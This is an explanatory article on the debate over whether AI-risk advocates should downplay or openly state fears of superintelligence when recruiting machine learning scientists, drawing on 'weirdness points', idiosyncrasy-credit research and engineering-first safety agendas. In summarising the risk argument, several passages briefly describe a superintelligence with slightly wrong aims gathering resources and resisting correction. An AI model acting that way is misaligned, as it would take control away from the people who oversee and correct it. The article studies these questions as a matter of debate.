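# The debate over strategic reticence about superintelligence when recruiting scientists to AI safety

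## What AI risk advocates faced when they approached machine learning researchers

Strategic reticence about superintelligence means keeping quiet about one's fears of very advanced AI, or voicing them late or mildly, to win people over. The alternative is candour, which means stating one's actual level of concern and the reasons for it at the outset, to any audience. Since about 2010, people who fear that AI could cause human extinction have argued over which approach to use when recruiting scientists to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm.

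In an ordinary conversation, a recruiter who thinks AI may kill everyone has to decide how to approach a machine learning researcher who thinks this is science fiction. The recruiter can begin with extinction and risk losing the researcher's attention immediately, or begin with a problem the researcher has met at work, such as an image classifier that fails on snowy roads, and raise extinction later or not at all. Teachers also choose which true reasons to put first for a given listener, a practice called audience-adapted framing. It becomes contentious when speakers leave out the reason that motivates them.

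### The fear and the argument for it

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's future. Alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, connects the two.

Advocates argued, roughly, that once AI systems can do AI research, they can build better systems, which can build better ones still, and their ability may climb far past the human level in a short time. Early writers called this an intelligence explosion. Advocates added that nobody knows how to write down human aims completely, or how to check that a system has adopted them. A superintelligence with slightly wrong aims, they said, would have reason to gather resources and resist correction, almost whatever those aims were, and by assumption it would be better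 at this than people are at preventing it. Every step is open to dispute. Recruiting researchers with this argument was awkward because in 2010 none of its steps described anything they could run on a computer.

### Two ways of working

Machine learning researchers build programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. In a typical project, the researcher trains a model on part of a public dataset, tests it on the rest, and compares its error rate with the best published result. A lower error rate counts as progress, and rivals can check it. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace this reliance on benchmarks to a radical change, beginning in the 1980s, in what AI researchers counted as scientific progress.

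The early AI risk writers worked more like philosophers, asking what would follow if a machine of a certain kind existed. The best-known example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns everything within reach into them, including people. Bostrom's argument used no dataset, and a rival could not run an experiment to show that its conclusion was wrong.

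Jacob Steinhardt, who entered machine learning in 2011, called the two approaches to AI risk Engineering and Philosophy in *More is different for AI* (2022). He wrote that both camps consider misaligned objectives a real problem, engineers because of cases like Facebook's recommender system and philosophers because of conceptual arguments. But they have different priorities. An engineer may study a self-driving car that errs in conditions missing from its training data, while a philosopher expects more data to fix such errors and worries about situations for which humans could not supply the data even in principle.

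Steinhardt found little respect in either direction. Committed engineers thought the philosophers "fundamentally confused and ungrounded", while committed philosophers thought most engineering work beside the point for long-term safety. He put the median machine learning researcher's sympathy for Philosophy at "~0%". That is an insider's impression and not a measurement, but it comes from someone who started mostly on the Engineering side and who came to think that his colleagues underrated the other one. (He also thought the philosophers underrated data.)

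### The organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI. He then came to fear what such a system might do, and the institute began working on how to make advanced AI safe instead. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By 2023–24 its leaders had concluded that human extinction was the default result of further AI development, and they shifted their effort towards policy and public communication.

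Yudkowsky also founded LessWrong in 2009 as a web forum about reasoning and the ways it goes wrong. Its members discussed AI risk heavily, and much of the dispute over how to talk to scientists took place there.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement for doing the most good with given resources. Many of its members came to rank AI among the gravest risks to humanity, and the movement became a main source of money and recruits for AI safety. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder with ties to the movement, recommended grants to MIRI of about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. People in these circles use the term "field-building" for the organised effort to bring researchers, students and money into AI safety.

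A scientist who looked into AI risk in 2010 found an institute outside any university and a forum with its own vocabulary. The scientist could not judge the field by the money and standing it later gained.

### Why the advocates wanted scientists, and why scientists held back

If alignment is a technical problem, the people best placed to solve it are those who can build and test learning systems. They also have a say in what laboratories build and how carefully they build it.

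Outsiders also take AI researchers' word about risk advocates. *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, a 2012 LessWrong post by a member of the institute, describes a potential supporter who sent the institute's summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and, apparently without reading further, replied with a critique of Ray Kurzweil's curves of accelerating technological change, which the summary did not mention. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), MIRI's president, Nate Soares, could advise readers to answer a dismissive listener in a way the institute could not in 2012, by pointing to the Nobel laureates, laboratory heads and highly cited researchers who see a real danger.

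Researchers were wary because of the field's history. They had promised thinking machines before, and funders cut their support in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s when results fell short. Researchers call these periods AI winters, and many who lived through them learned to promise little. Warnings about superintelligence depend on the same forecast as the old promises, that machines will match human thought and then surpass it, so researchers who remembered the winters could easily take the warnings for more hype.

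Researchers' dislike of speculation has outlasted the AI winters. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in a large survey of AI researchers and later regretted it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes him as saying that the survey emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would come about. Another researcher, Thomas Dietterich, liked some of the questions but wanted a careful risk analysis instead of a question about how much to worry. Both complaints are about method, so a recruiter can partly answer them by naming a mechanism, but not by merely sounding less alarmed.

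A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. Karanam reported in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 5% named hype. One respondent complained of people who see AI as an evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

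An earlier survey complicates this apparent indifference. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers to divide their probability among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports that the median respondent put 5% on the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Both results can be right, because someone may give catastrophe a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud or unemployment. AI Impacts also mentioned extinction in its question, whereas the London team waited for respondents to raise it. Many researchers seem to have assigned the danger some probability but given it very little attention, so a recruiter who expects flat disbelief will often have misjudged the listener, at least since 2022.

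### MIRI's change of name

In the 2012 post about the institute's name, the author asked whether the name was keeping away the people the institute most wanted to reach. The author used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, but since Kurzweil's 2005 book most people had taken it to mean accelerating change. A British friend of the author avoided the word when talking about AI risk, because the people he knew thought Kurzweil's version "a bit mental".

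One commenter knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed the institute out of hand because of its name. Another doubted that a better name would have won such a person over, since many of the institute's premises seemed more far-fetched than the singularity. A third pointed out that the word "singularity" attracted clever people who were already comfortable with weird ideas, and that a bland name would lose this advantage. Several liked "Center for AI Safety", which a different organisation adopted ten years later. The commenters had already raised most of the questions in the later debate: whether strangeness repels the right people, whether hiding it only postpones the rejection, and whom a respectable front fails to attract.

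The institute gave a more ordinary reason when it changed its name. Singularity University, a separate body, had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in December 2012. As part of the deal, MIRI (2013) explained, the institute agreed to rename itself so that people wouldn't confuse the two brands. Scientists' tastes did affect the choice of the new name. In the institute's market research, researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and MIRI modelled its name on the deliberately general names of university centres.

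The renaming is therefore not a clear case of strategic reticence. The sale forced the change, although people at the institute had been considering one for scientists' sake some months earlier. The same announcement also openly restated the institute's mission, "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society".

### The dispute from 2008 to 2026

Yudkowsky described the danger to academic readers in a 2008 book chapter, one of several speculative works that ended with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. In 2010, LessWrong members argued openly over whether the institute's manner and its more extravagant claims were driving away people it needed. The institute changed its name in 2013. An open letter in 2015 recast safety in engineering terms, as did a 2016 list of research problems by scientists from Google, OpenAI and several universities. In May 2023,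 hundreds of AI professors and the heads of leading AI companies signed a public statement that named extinction as a risk. The dispute revived in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Soares accused people on his own side of being "far too cowardly" in what they said. It intensified in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

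During these years, people took four positions on how openly to discuss superintelligence when recruiting scientists. Some advocates wanted to limit how many unusual claims they made, because they thought listeners would stop taking them seriously after too many. An effective altruist's post popularized this idea as "weirdness points". Others wanted to recruit through engineering problems, arguing that a scientist could do useful safety work without believing in extinction. Defenders of candour argued that people respond well to a plainly stated fear and notice when someone is hiding one. Some critics objected to quiet recruitment chiefly because the field might lose its purpose if it filled with people who did not share it.

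### Scientists, politicians and the public

People on every side of this dispute draw evidence from the audience they know, but the audiences differ. Recruiters ask scientists for years of work, and scientists can check the technical claims. Politicians decide whether to back a law and must answer to voters. Members of the public give an opinion, perhaps a vote, and few stake their professional reputations on it.

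Researchers and the public also start from different views of AI. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) builds on a 2024 Pew Research Center survey that compared more than 5,000 American adults with more than 1,000 US-based experts who had published on AI. In that survey, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, against 17% of the public. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) also reports Pew's finding that 51% of the public was more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 15% of the experts. General concern need not mean fear of extinction, but by September 2026 about two-thirds of respondents in an American poll saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). An alarming message that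 many voters already partly believe may still fail to persuade machine learning researchers.

Soares's evidence for candour comes mainly from outside the group that a recruiter of scientists has to persuade. When he and Yudkowsky sought endorsements for their book, they approached about seven national security professionals, and five gave strong praise. Public figures whom they reached through slight personal connections mostly responded warmly. But "most people who work in AI declined to comment", Soares wrote, and so did most elected officials, though some of these praised the book in private. Silence may reflect an employer's rules as much as disagreement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an event at Harvard University, notes that there is little research on how people with different degrees of familiarity with the subject change their minds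 when they hear the arguments.

The scientists have also changed. After Coxon's resignation, staff at several leading laboratories publicly agreed with him. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) includes nine such statements. In one, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Coxon had complained that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". He was accusing scientists already inside the laboratories of strategic reticence.

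Two months later, a survey found that more than half of AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. Researchers could favour a slowdown because of many worries besides extinction. Still, recruiters in 2026 are speaking to researchers whose colleagues have voiced such fears openly, so a good reception now is weak evidence that the same words would have worked on the researcher who stopped reading at "Singularity".

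## The case for rationing unusual claims

The researcher who stopped reading at "Singularity" in 2012 judged the whole question by one odd word. Advocates of rationing expect this to happen often. They argue that listeners will tolerate only a few strange opinions before dismissing the speaker as a crank, so anyone who holds several should choose which ones to voice.

The best-known version of this argument is *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely*, which the effective altruist Peter Wildeford, then writing as Peter Hurford, published on 27 November 2014. He wrote it because he had heard people talk of weirdness points many times but could not find a definitive account. The economist Robin Hanson had already advised contrarians to conform in most things and dissent in a few chosen ones. The essayist Gwern drew on Hanson to describe an "idiosyncrasy budget" in *Spend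 Writing Weirdness Points Well*, a note from 2013 that he later updated.

### Wildeford's argument

Wildeford was writing for effective altruists, who often held many unpopular views at once. His examples included universal vegetarianism, open borders, a universal basic income, cryonics (preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them) and research into "Friendly AI", an early name for safe AI. He did not object to weirdness itself, and pointed out that the movements against slavery and for democracy had once seemed weird too.

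He thought three habits of mind made people resist such ideas. People tend to reject a claim that sounds absurd even when the evidence for it is overwhelming (the absurdity heuristic). They also treat the number of believers as evidence, so a claim with few believers starts at a disadvantage (social proof). And they let their impression of one trait affect how they judge the rest, so someone with odd opinions about food seems odd about AI as well (the halo effect). The halo effect matters most to the case for rationing, because without it listeners would judge each claim separately and a speaker could voice any number of them. It also explains why rationing helps, since one strange belief looks more normal in a person who is normal in most respects.

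Wildeford concluded that someone who urges friends to give half their income to MIRI, go vegan, sign up for cryonics and demand open borders will meet a lot of resistance, and would probably do better to promote only the most important one. If moving donations to health in poor countries does more good than campaigning for open borders, the campaigner should drop open borders. He also told readers to dress conventionally, because a man who wears a dress in public uses up points on fighting prejudice about appearance. And he preferred ordinary proposals that would do almost as much good as startling ones. For example, an American who wants a universal basic income could argue for a better earned income tax credit, which supplements low wages, and for looser zoning laws.

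He also recommended two sales techniques. To get a foot in the door, the persuader asks for a small donation and works up to a pledge of a tenth of the person's income. In the door-in-the-face technique, the persuader asks for the pledge first, and after a refusal asks for something smaller. (Whether such methods deceive people is a separate quarrel.)

He also suggested that effective altruism tie its causes less closely together, for example by leaving AI risk to MIRI and saying little about it at 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation. A student deciding what to research might well have consulted 80,000 Hours, so this would have kept the subject from some of the most likely recruits.

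Wildeford wrote that he didn't think the evidence was "all that strong", called himself sceptical, and expected to make only minor changes to his own life. He asked for a review of the literature and for market research on how weird each belief seemed. He was right to be cautious, because a bias against absurd claims does not show that listeners have a single limited tolerance for all of a speaker's claims. He also described no experiment in which a speaker's third odd opinion did more damage than the first.

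### What rationing asks of a recruiter

Taken literally, the argument supports strategic reticence less than people might suppose, because a recruiter whose only cause is AI risk has nothing more important to save points for. They should keep quiet about cryonics and diet and spend all their points on superintelligence, as MIRI would have continued to do under Wildeford's plan.

The advice to prefer ordinary proposals that are almost as good as unusual ones does lead to silence about extinction. Suppose a scientist who makes image classifiers work on snowy roads contributes nearly as much to safety as one who studies superintelligence. The recruiter can then ask for the classifier work and keep the fear of extinction private. Those who recruit through engineering problems think the substitute is often that good, and their critics think it usually isn't. The argument for rationing unusual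 claims cannot settle that disagreement, which is about which research reduces the danger.

Someone asked the journalist Tom Chivers, *How nervous should we be about talking about/recommending action on AI risk?* The questioner imagined a large sponsored event with three recommended charities and asked whether MIRI should be one of them. Chivers likes MIRI but would probably have left it out, because newcomers to effective altruism already have to accept that giving to Cancer Research UK is a poor use of money, and AI risk uses up far more weirdness points than deworming does. He thought people could still discuss AI risk if they showed that they had reached it by the same expected-value reasoning that led them to bed nets. But he warned that anyone who pretended not to worry about it would seem to be hiding the strange part "behind a friendly facade", a tactic he compared to Scientology's.

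Gwern proposed that the stranger a piece's content is, the plainer its form should be. He observed that Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about many of the same ideas, but satirists mocked Yudkowsky, whose writing took unusual forms, and not Bostrom. A recruiter who follows this advice can state the fear of extinction in full, as long as it appears in a dry, conventionally structured paper. But Bostrom also had the backing of the University of Oxford, as Gwern acknowledged, and two writers are too few to separate the effect of style from the effect of prestige.

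One of Wildeford's commenters objected that "weird" lumps together several bad impressions. In the post's own examples, the punk-rock vegan comes across as unserious, the person who wants both cryonics and open borders seems to form beliefs in an untrustworthy way, and the campaigner for a basic income looks like an unrealistic political ally. Each impression needs its own answer. Wildeford called this analysis reasonable and was willing to let it replace his own. The distinction matters for recruiting scientists because a researcher who hears about extinction may suspect that the speaker cannot do the mathematics, belongs to a cult, or wants to shut the field down. Solid technical work answers the first suspicion but does little about the second. Van Erven complained that a survey asked about extinction without naming a mechanism. To meet that objection, a recruiter would need to describe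 a mechanism rather than just say less about extinction.

### Credit that a person can earn

Another commenter told Wildeford that social psychologists already called his idea "idiosyncrasy credits". The term comes from Hollander's *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (1958), and his theory differs from the 2014 post in ways that matter to a recruiter.

Psychologists described leaders both as people who uphold their group's norms and as people free to change them. Hollander wanted to explain this paradox, and argued that both descriptions are true at different times. Newcomers who conform and show competence build up good impressions among the other members, and can later draw on them to behave in ways the group would not accept from anyone else.

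Hollander defined a member's credit as the amount of deviation from common expectations that the group will allow before it imposes sanctions. Competence at the group's main activity adds to this credit, as do unrelated qualities such as good humour or status in the wider world. Recent deviation reduces it, though the same act reduces it less for a high-status member than for a marginal one. When the credit reaches zero, the group stops seeing the person as a member. In Hollander's examples from 1958, publicly espousing Communism would quickly use up an American's credit, and growing a beard might use up one fraternity man's credit while hardly affecting another's.

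So the amount of credit a person has, in Hollander's sense, depends on the group. *Can you gain weirdness points*, a later forum post, likewise observes that idiosyncrasy credits depend on a particular group's expectations rather than society's. Advocates who approached machine learning researchers from outside the field in 2010 could have had plenty of credit on LessWrong and almost none with those researchers.

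In 1960 Hollander tested whether the timing of nonconformity affects a person's influence. He placed a confederate, who was usually right about the task, in groups of male engineering students and had him break the group's rules of procedure at different stages. The confederate had more influence when he followed the rules first and broke them later than when he broke them from the start. This directly supports earning credit with a group before departing from its norms, but only for small departures such as breaking a rule of procedure, which is much milder than telling colleagues that their work might kill everyone.

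Under Hollander's 1958 theory, conforming now in order to speak later also carries risks. He thought a leader's status may be at risk if members do not see the leader's wish to belong as strong and sincere. A recruiter who takes up machine learning only to convert its practitioners could seem insincere once they find out. He also noted that some groups expect their leaders to innovate, and that a leader who plays safe in such a group can lose status.

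High standing may not protect a dissenter either. In his 1967 doctoral thesis, *Status, Expectations and Sanctions for Deviance*, Wahrman proposed that groups first excuse or misread a respected member's deviation, but punish it more severely than a lesser member's once they can no longer deny it. He had 40 male students discuss the case of a delinquent boy by exchanging notes with what they believed were two undergraduates and a graduate student, but he had prepared those participants' notes himself. The supposed graduate student kept recommending discipline, while everyone else agreed that the boy needed warmth. Nineteen of the students had learned that the graduate student scored six out of ten on a test of insight, and the other 21 that he scored nine.

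He lost esteem and annoyed the students in both conditions. Wahrman had predicted a harsher reaction to the higher scorer but did not find one. He judged his test inconclusive because both scores had led the students to expect a lot. The loss of esteem still fits Hollander's account, in which even a respected person loses esteem by dissenting openly.

Gwern cites Jürgen Schmidhuber as an example from machine learning of competence that failed to win goodwill. Schmidhuber's laboratory did much of the groundwork for deep learning, but Gwern thinks he missed out on many of the rewards because of how he dealt with people.

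### Minorities with no credit to spend

Serge Moscovici and his colleagues doubted that dissenters need to earn credibility first. Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) showed blue slides to groups of six, in which two members were confederates who called the slides green. The participants were women, 172 in all according to tutor2u's *Minority Influence*. The confederates had no record of competence or conformity, and their claim was plainly false.

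*Conformity and Deviance*, a textbook chapter on small groups, reports the results of an experiment in which each group judged the colour of 36 slides. When the confederates said "green" every time, 8.42% of the real participants' answers were also "green", and 32% of the participants gave that answer at least once. When the confederates said "green" for only 24 of the slides, 1.25% of the participants' answers were "green". The experimenters then tested people alone on ambiguous blue-green slides. Those who had sat with consistent confederates were especially inclined to call them green, which suggests that they had changed how they classified colours rather than just being polite.

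This offers defenders of candour some encouragement. Strangers who repeated an absurd claim without wavering swayed some of their listeners, while those who wavered had almost no effect. But even in the consistent condition the effect was small, and about eleven answers in twelve did not follow the confederates. In research with mock juries, according to the same chapter, the majority prevailed about 90% of the time and the minority about 5%. The confederates also made only one odd claim, repeated 36 times, which is close to what Wildeford recommended. The experiment therefore counts against hedging more than against rationing.

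Later work helps explain why recruiters may not notice when they have persuaded someone. In 1983 Maass and Clark had people read summaries of a discussion about gay rights in which four speakers took one side and one took the other. Readers who expected the group to learn their opinions moved towards the four, while readers who expected their opinions to stay private moved towards the one. A scientist who brushes off the subject in a seminar may therefore be more persuaded than they let on. The officials who praised Soares and Yudkowsky's book in private but would not endorse it fit this pattern.

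In a less encouraging 1992 study, Trost, Maass and Kenrick gave students arguments for compulsory final examinations and attributed them to either a majority or a minority of the student body. Students told that the examinations would start in nine years, too late to affect them, were persuaded more by the minority's arguments than by the majority's. When students were told that the examinations would start in one year, the minority's arguments provoked mostly hostile thoughts and did not change their opinions. Machine learning researchers who hear that their field endangers everyone are more like the students who would have to sit the examinations.

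### Three models of one conversation

Psychologists ran these experiments on colours, case histories and examinations, so advocates have had to guess which results carry over to scientists and superintelligence. In *The economy of weirdness* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts set out several rival accounts of how weirdness works. Wildeford's model, Hollander's and one of Grace's lead to quite different advice. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a recruiter is speaking to 100 machine learning researchers and holds two unusual beliefs: that superintelligence may cause human extinction and that people should sign up for cryonics.

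Suppose each researcher has a fixed budget of 10 points for a recruiter's unusual claims. The extinction claim uses 8 points and cryonics uses 5. Either fits within the budget, but together they use 13 and the audience stops listening, so the recruiter should talk about extinction and leave out cryonics. If the extinction claim uses 12 points, as it may have in 2010, it exceeds the budget even if the recruiter says nothing else unusual. The recruiter then has to offer something milder or find another audience. A fixed budget justifies strategic reticence only in this second case.

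Several of Wildeford's readers disliked the word "set" in his title. One argued that speakers have no fixed number of points and can be as weird as they like, but that people listen less the weirder they are, which is sometimes worth accepting. Emery Cooper was more worried about the effect on people who already feel odd. If everyone has the same allowance, those who seem unusual because of neurodivergence or appearance have used much of theirs before they do anything. As a newcomer to effective altruism who had long feared being disliked, Cooper began to feel that every weird act harmed the movement and made the world worse. Cooper became less confident, more afraid of doing anything and, Cooper suspected, less likeable. Cooper still saw some merit in the idea for people in policy or very public roles. But the advice may harm a research field that needs independent thinkers if it makes some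 of them afraid to speak.

Suppose the recruiter can earn credit, starting as a newcomer with 4 points and gaining 2 for each contribution the researchers value, such as a good paper or a useful dataset. After two contributions the recruiter has 8 points, but making the extinction claim uses up all 8, and by Hollander's definition a balance of zero ends the recruiter's membership. After three contributions the recruiter has 10 points and can make the claim with 2 left. The recruiter should therefore do respected work first and talk about extinction afterwards.

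Reticence is only temporary on this model, but it has drawbacks. The three contributions may take years, and someone who expects superintelligence soon may think that is too long. The recruiter may also keep finding reasons to wait until they have more credibility. A late change of subject can also look bad. Grace pointed out that someone who advocates aid to poor countries and then suddenly switches to space travel may seem flaky, unless they had explained all along that they were looking for the most cost-effective cause. A scientist who works on reliability for five years and then announces a fear of extinction has the same problem if colleagues hadn't heard the reason earlier.

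One commenter on Wildeford's post suggested that a researcher who seldom deals with the public can make more unusual claims than their own credibility would support if allies later clarify and soften the arguments. On this view, Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees made Yudkowsky's ideas more appealing by lending them academic prestige.

Unusual claims may also select for researchers who will change what they work on. Suppose a plain statement about extinction repels 90 of 100 researchers and interests 10, of whom 4 change what they work on. Suppose a mild talk about reliability leaves 60 of them well disposed, but only 1 changes direction. The mild talk would then be better for collecting signatures on an open letter, but the plain statement would recruit four times as many people to work on superintelligence.

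Grace used a similar ratio, a trait that 90% of people dislike and the rest like. It would hurt somebody who needs most people to find them basically acceptable, but could help somebody who needs a few people to like them very much, for example to fund an experimental research organisation. She added that unusual views often appeal to the same people. If cryonics attracts one researcher in ten regardless of what they think about extinction, mentioning it cuts the 10 interested listeners to 1. If it attracts mainly those same 10, the recruiter loses hardly any of them. With a fixed budget, by contrast, the second unusual claim makes the audience stop listening.

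A commenter named Ryan pressed this objection on Wildeford. He argued that the most valuable contributors to effective altruism's ideas so far were people like Rees, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, who largely judged ideas by their content. He thought such people would not listen at all without some unorthodoxy. Wildeford answered that famous people can get away with being openly weird because of what they have already achieved, but ordinary members talking to their friends cannot. Ryan replied that he had offered these people as an audience to win over, not as models to copy. Neither counted the prominent people whom the same unorthodoxy had put off, so Ryan's examples, all people who had stayed, were bound to make it look effective.

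The filter also does more harm among scientists than among strangers. Grace warned that people who dislike a speaker often come to dislike the speaker's causes, which is especially harmful when the aim is to spread an idea. After the talk, the 90 researchers in the example will still review papers, sit on hiring committees and supervise the students whom the recruiter hopes to reach next. A filter therefore suits a field that needs its first few committed people, while earned credit is better for one that needs jobs and publications in an established discipline. AI safety had both needs, which may be why neither side's examples persuaded the other.

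### Wildeford's second thoughts

In 2022 Wildeford commented under his old post that people had taken it more seriously than he wanted. He wrote that effective altruism had lacked credibility in 2014 and needed to look a bit more "normal". He thought that by 2022 it had enough credibility to be weird, and that weirdness had even become an asset because it drew attention to neglected subjects such as AI risk and the possible sentience of digital minds. He was no longer sure that the post had done more good than harm.

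He still thought that unusual claims used up credit, but he now said the movement had more of it, which applies Hollander's theory to a whole movement. In that theory, however, credit is earned with a particular group, and what effective altruism had earned with donors and the public did not automatically count with machine learning researchers. In the same year, Steinhardt estimated that the median researcher had roughly zero sympathy for the philosophers' way of thinking about AI risk.

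## The case for recruiting through engineering problems

Advocates of recruiting through engineering problems point out that machine learning researchers who dismiss talk of superintelligence will still spend months on a classifier that fails on unusual images. They argue that researchers join a field when they see a problem they can make progress on, and that fixing failures in real systems is worthwhile whether or not AI could cause human extinction. People who want safer cars can then write the same paper as people who fear extinction. The best-known example of this approach is Concrete Problems in AI Safety, a 2016 list of research problems. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic and was still warning about the tone of AI risk talk in 2026.

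### Why a problem may recruit better than a warning

Dan Hendrycks made the fullest version of this case while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) presents four problems as ready for research: making systems withstand hazards, detecting hazards, steering systems towards the right aims, and reducing the dangers of deploying them.

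In a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks explained the strategy behind the paper. He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, because he thought safe systems would require many small improvements in a short time, more than "a few card-carrying x-risk researchers with the purest intentions" could produce. He thought research only on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human breadth of ability, would never attract thousands of people, so he planned to win researchers over with interesting problems and prestige instead of "alignment philosophy arguments". He also expected that a community unwilling to address risks it could already see would be even less willing to address unfamiliar ones.

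Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside extended the argument in 2022 in Pragmatic AI Safety, a series of forum posts. They argued that because researchers compete on benchmarks, the way to start a new line of work is to turn a vague goal into a benchmark. Hendrycks had classed about 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2021, one of the field's main conferences, as safety research. He and Woodside wanted to raise that share above 30%. They did not think money would achieve this, because several of the most eminent researchers had kept university posts although companies would have paid them more, apparently because they cared most about interesting problems.

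According to Hendrycks and Woodside, most researchers hope their work will do great good and brush off complaints about its dangers, especially from people who have contributed little to the field. They associate extinction with sensational news stories and prophecies of doom. In 2022 even "safety" was close to a toxic word, although it was becoming respectable through its links with reliability and robustness. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore advised advocates to keep their "contribution to complaint ratio" high. They acknowledged that their account of researchers' attitudes came mainly from Hendrycks's personal experience.

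They had another reason for recruiting widely. New methods regularly replace old ones in machine learning, and few techniques that a safety researcher might have invented in the late 2000s would have survived the arrival of deep learning. Datasets and people outlast these changes. If more people had worked on safety in 2009, more professors would have been training safety students in 2022. On this argument, recruiting someone is worthwhile even if their first project becomes obsolete.

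People may agree with a mild pitch but not act on it. One commenter on *On presenting the case for AI risk* (2022) found that most people accepted a gently presented case, but none who weren't already effective altruists had changed what they did. The engineering approach addresses this problem because it requires a much smaller change. A researcher who already builds image classifiers can take up a robustness benchmark without changing careers or adopting a new view of the future.

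### What the recruiters did with their fear

A writer who recruits scientists through engineering problems can still state a fear of extinction. The writer can also bracket the fear, by telling readers that the question exists and setting it aside; postpone it, by starting with engineering and raising extinction later; or hide it, by writing so that readers will not learn that extinction is among the writer's reasons.

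*The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, a 2018 essay, is a clear case of bracketing. The essayist had read a New York Times article about Elon Musk's warnings, in which the head of the Allen Institute called worry about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. The essayist wrote that machine learning researchers think of themselves as scientists and are likely to scoff at philosophers who call their science dangerous. The essay therefore explicitly leaves aside whether superintelligence is possible and focuses on algorithms that already make decisions affecting people's daily lives, although researchers admit that they do not deeply understand their most successful methods. The essayist recommended five pieces of work, including Concrete Problems and a paper on training systems from human preferences. Readers learn that there is a dispute about extinction and that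 the essayist has not tried to settle it.

In the first post of *More is different for AI*, Steinhardt wrote that the philosophers think misaligned objectives could threaten humanity's existence, but he gave no estimate of his own there. He then argued from evidence that engineers accept. Because machine learning systems have changed in kind as they grew, he wrote, forecasts based only on today's systems or on comparisons with humans will miss things, and thought experiments can help anticipate them. He added that some failures may be absent from existing systems and then arrive too fast for a wait-and-see approach.

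A reader of Steinhardt's next post, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, objected that all its evidence for sudden changes came from engineering rather than philosophy. Steinhardt replied that both approaches had strengths. He thought researchers relied about 95% on empiricism and 5% on philosophy when making predictions, and he wanted a split closer to even.

Samuel Bowman, who studies language models at New York University, described *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) on the Alignment Forum as an attempt to introduce researchers in natural language processing to AI risk. He had found at conferences that most of them did not know the arguments. In the paper, he told them that they were understating how well their systems worked. He warned in the abstract that this damaged their credibility on present harms, such as biased résumé screening, and only afterwards that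 it left them unprepared for the "potentially enormous impacts" of later advances. He called this approach "slightly odd" because it introduced AI risk through debates already active in the field.

In 2022 Bowman dropped the indirect route and told language researchers that the risk from their technology was potentially catastrophic. He gave them the familiar argument about systems that gather power and resist correction. He expected readers to ask whether this was really about effective altruism or "Those Weird Rationalists", and answered that such groups had no special claim to the ideas. He then said that alignment was full of open problems that looked like ordinary language research, and that he was starting a group to work on them. About a dozen researchers joined at the outset, though he noted that not all of them would endorse everything he had written. He was open about his motive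 and still recruited people who did not fully share it. Machine learning researchers who later rated introductory readings on AI risk thought well of both Steinhardt's and Bowman's.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* comes closest to hiding the motive. Hendrycks and colleagues defined their subject as research to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Hendrycks told readers of the Alignment Newsletter that the team had left out the term "AGI" to avoid alienating people. He said they had also kept existential risks implicit, hinted at them or written "permanent catastrophe" to prevent "needless dismissiveness". He would have enjoyed explaining at length why anomaly detection (noticing when something unusual is happening) was indispensable for reducing existential risk, but the paper does not make that argument.

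But Hendrycks published his explanation where anyone could read it. In Pragmatic AI Safety, he and Woodside revisited many of the same problems and gave the existential reason for each. They wrote that much of the original paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion. They therefore stated the motive to forum readers, most of whom shared it, and advised them to be careful about stating it to everyone else.

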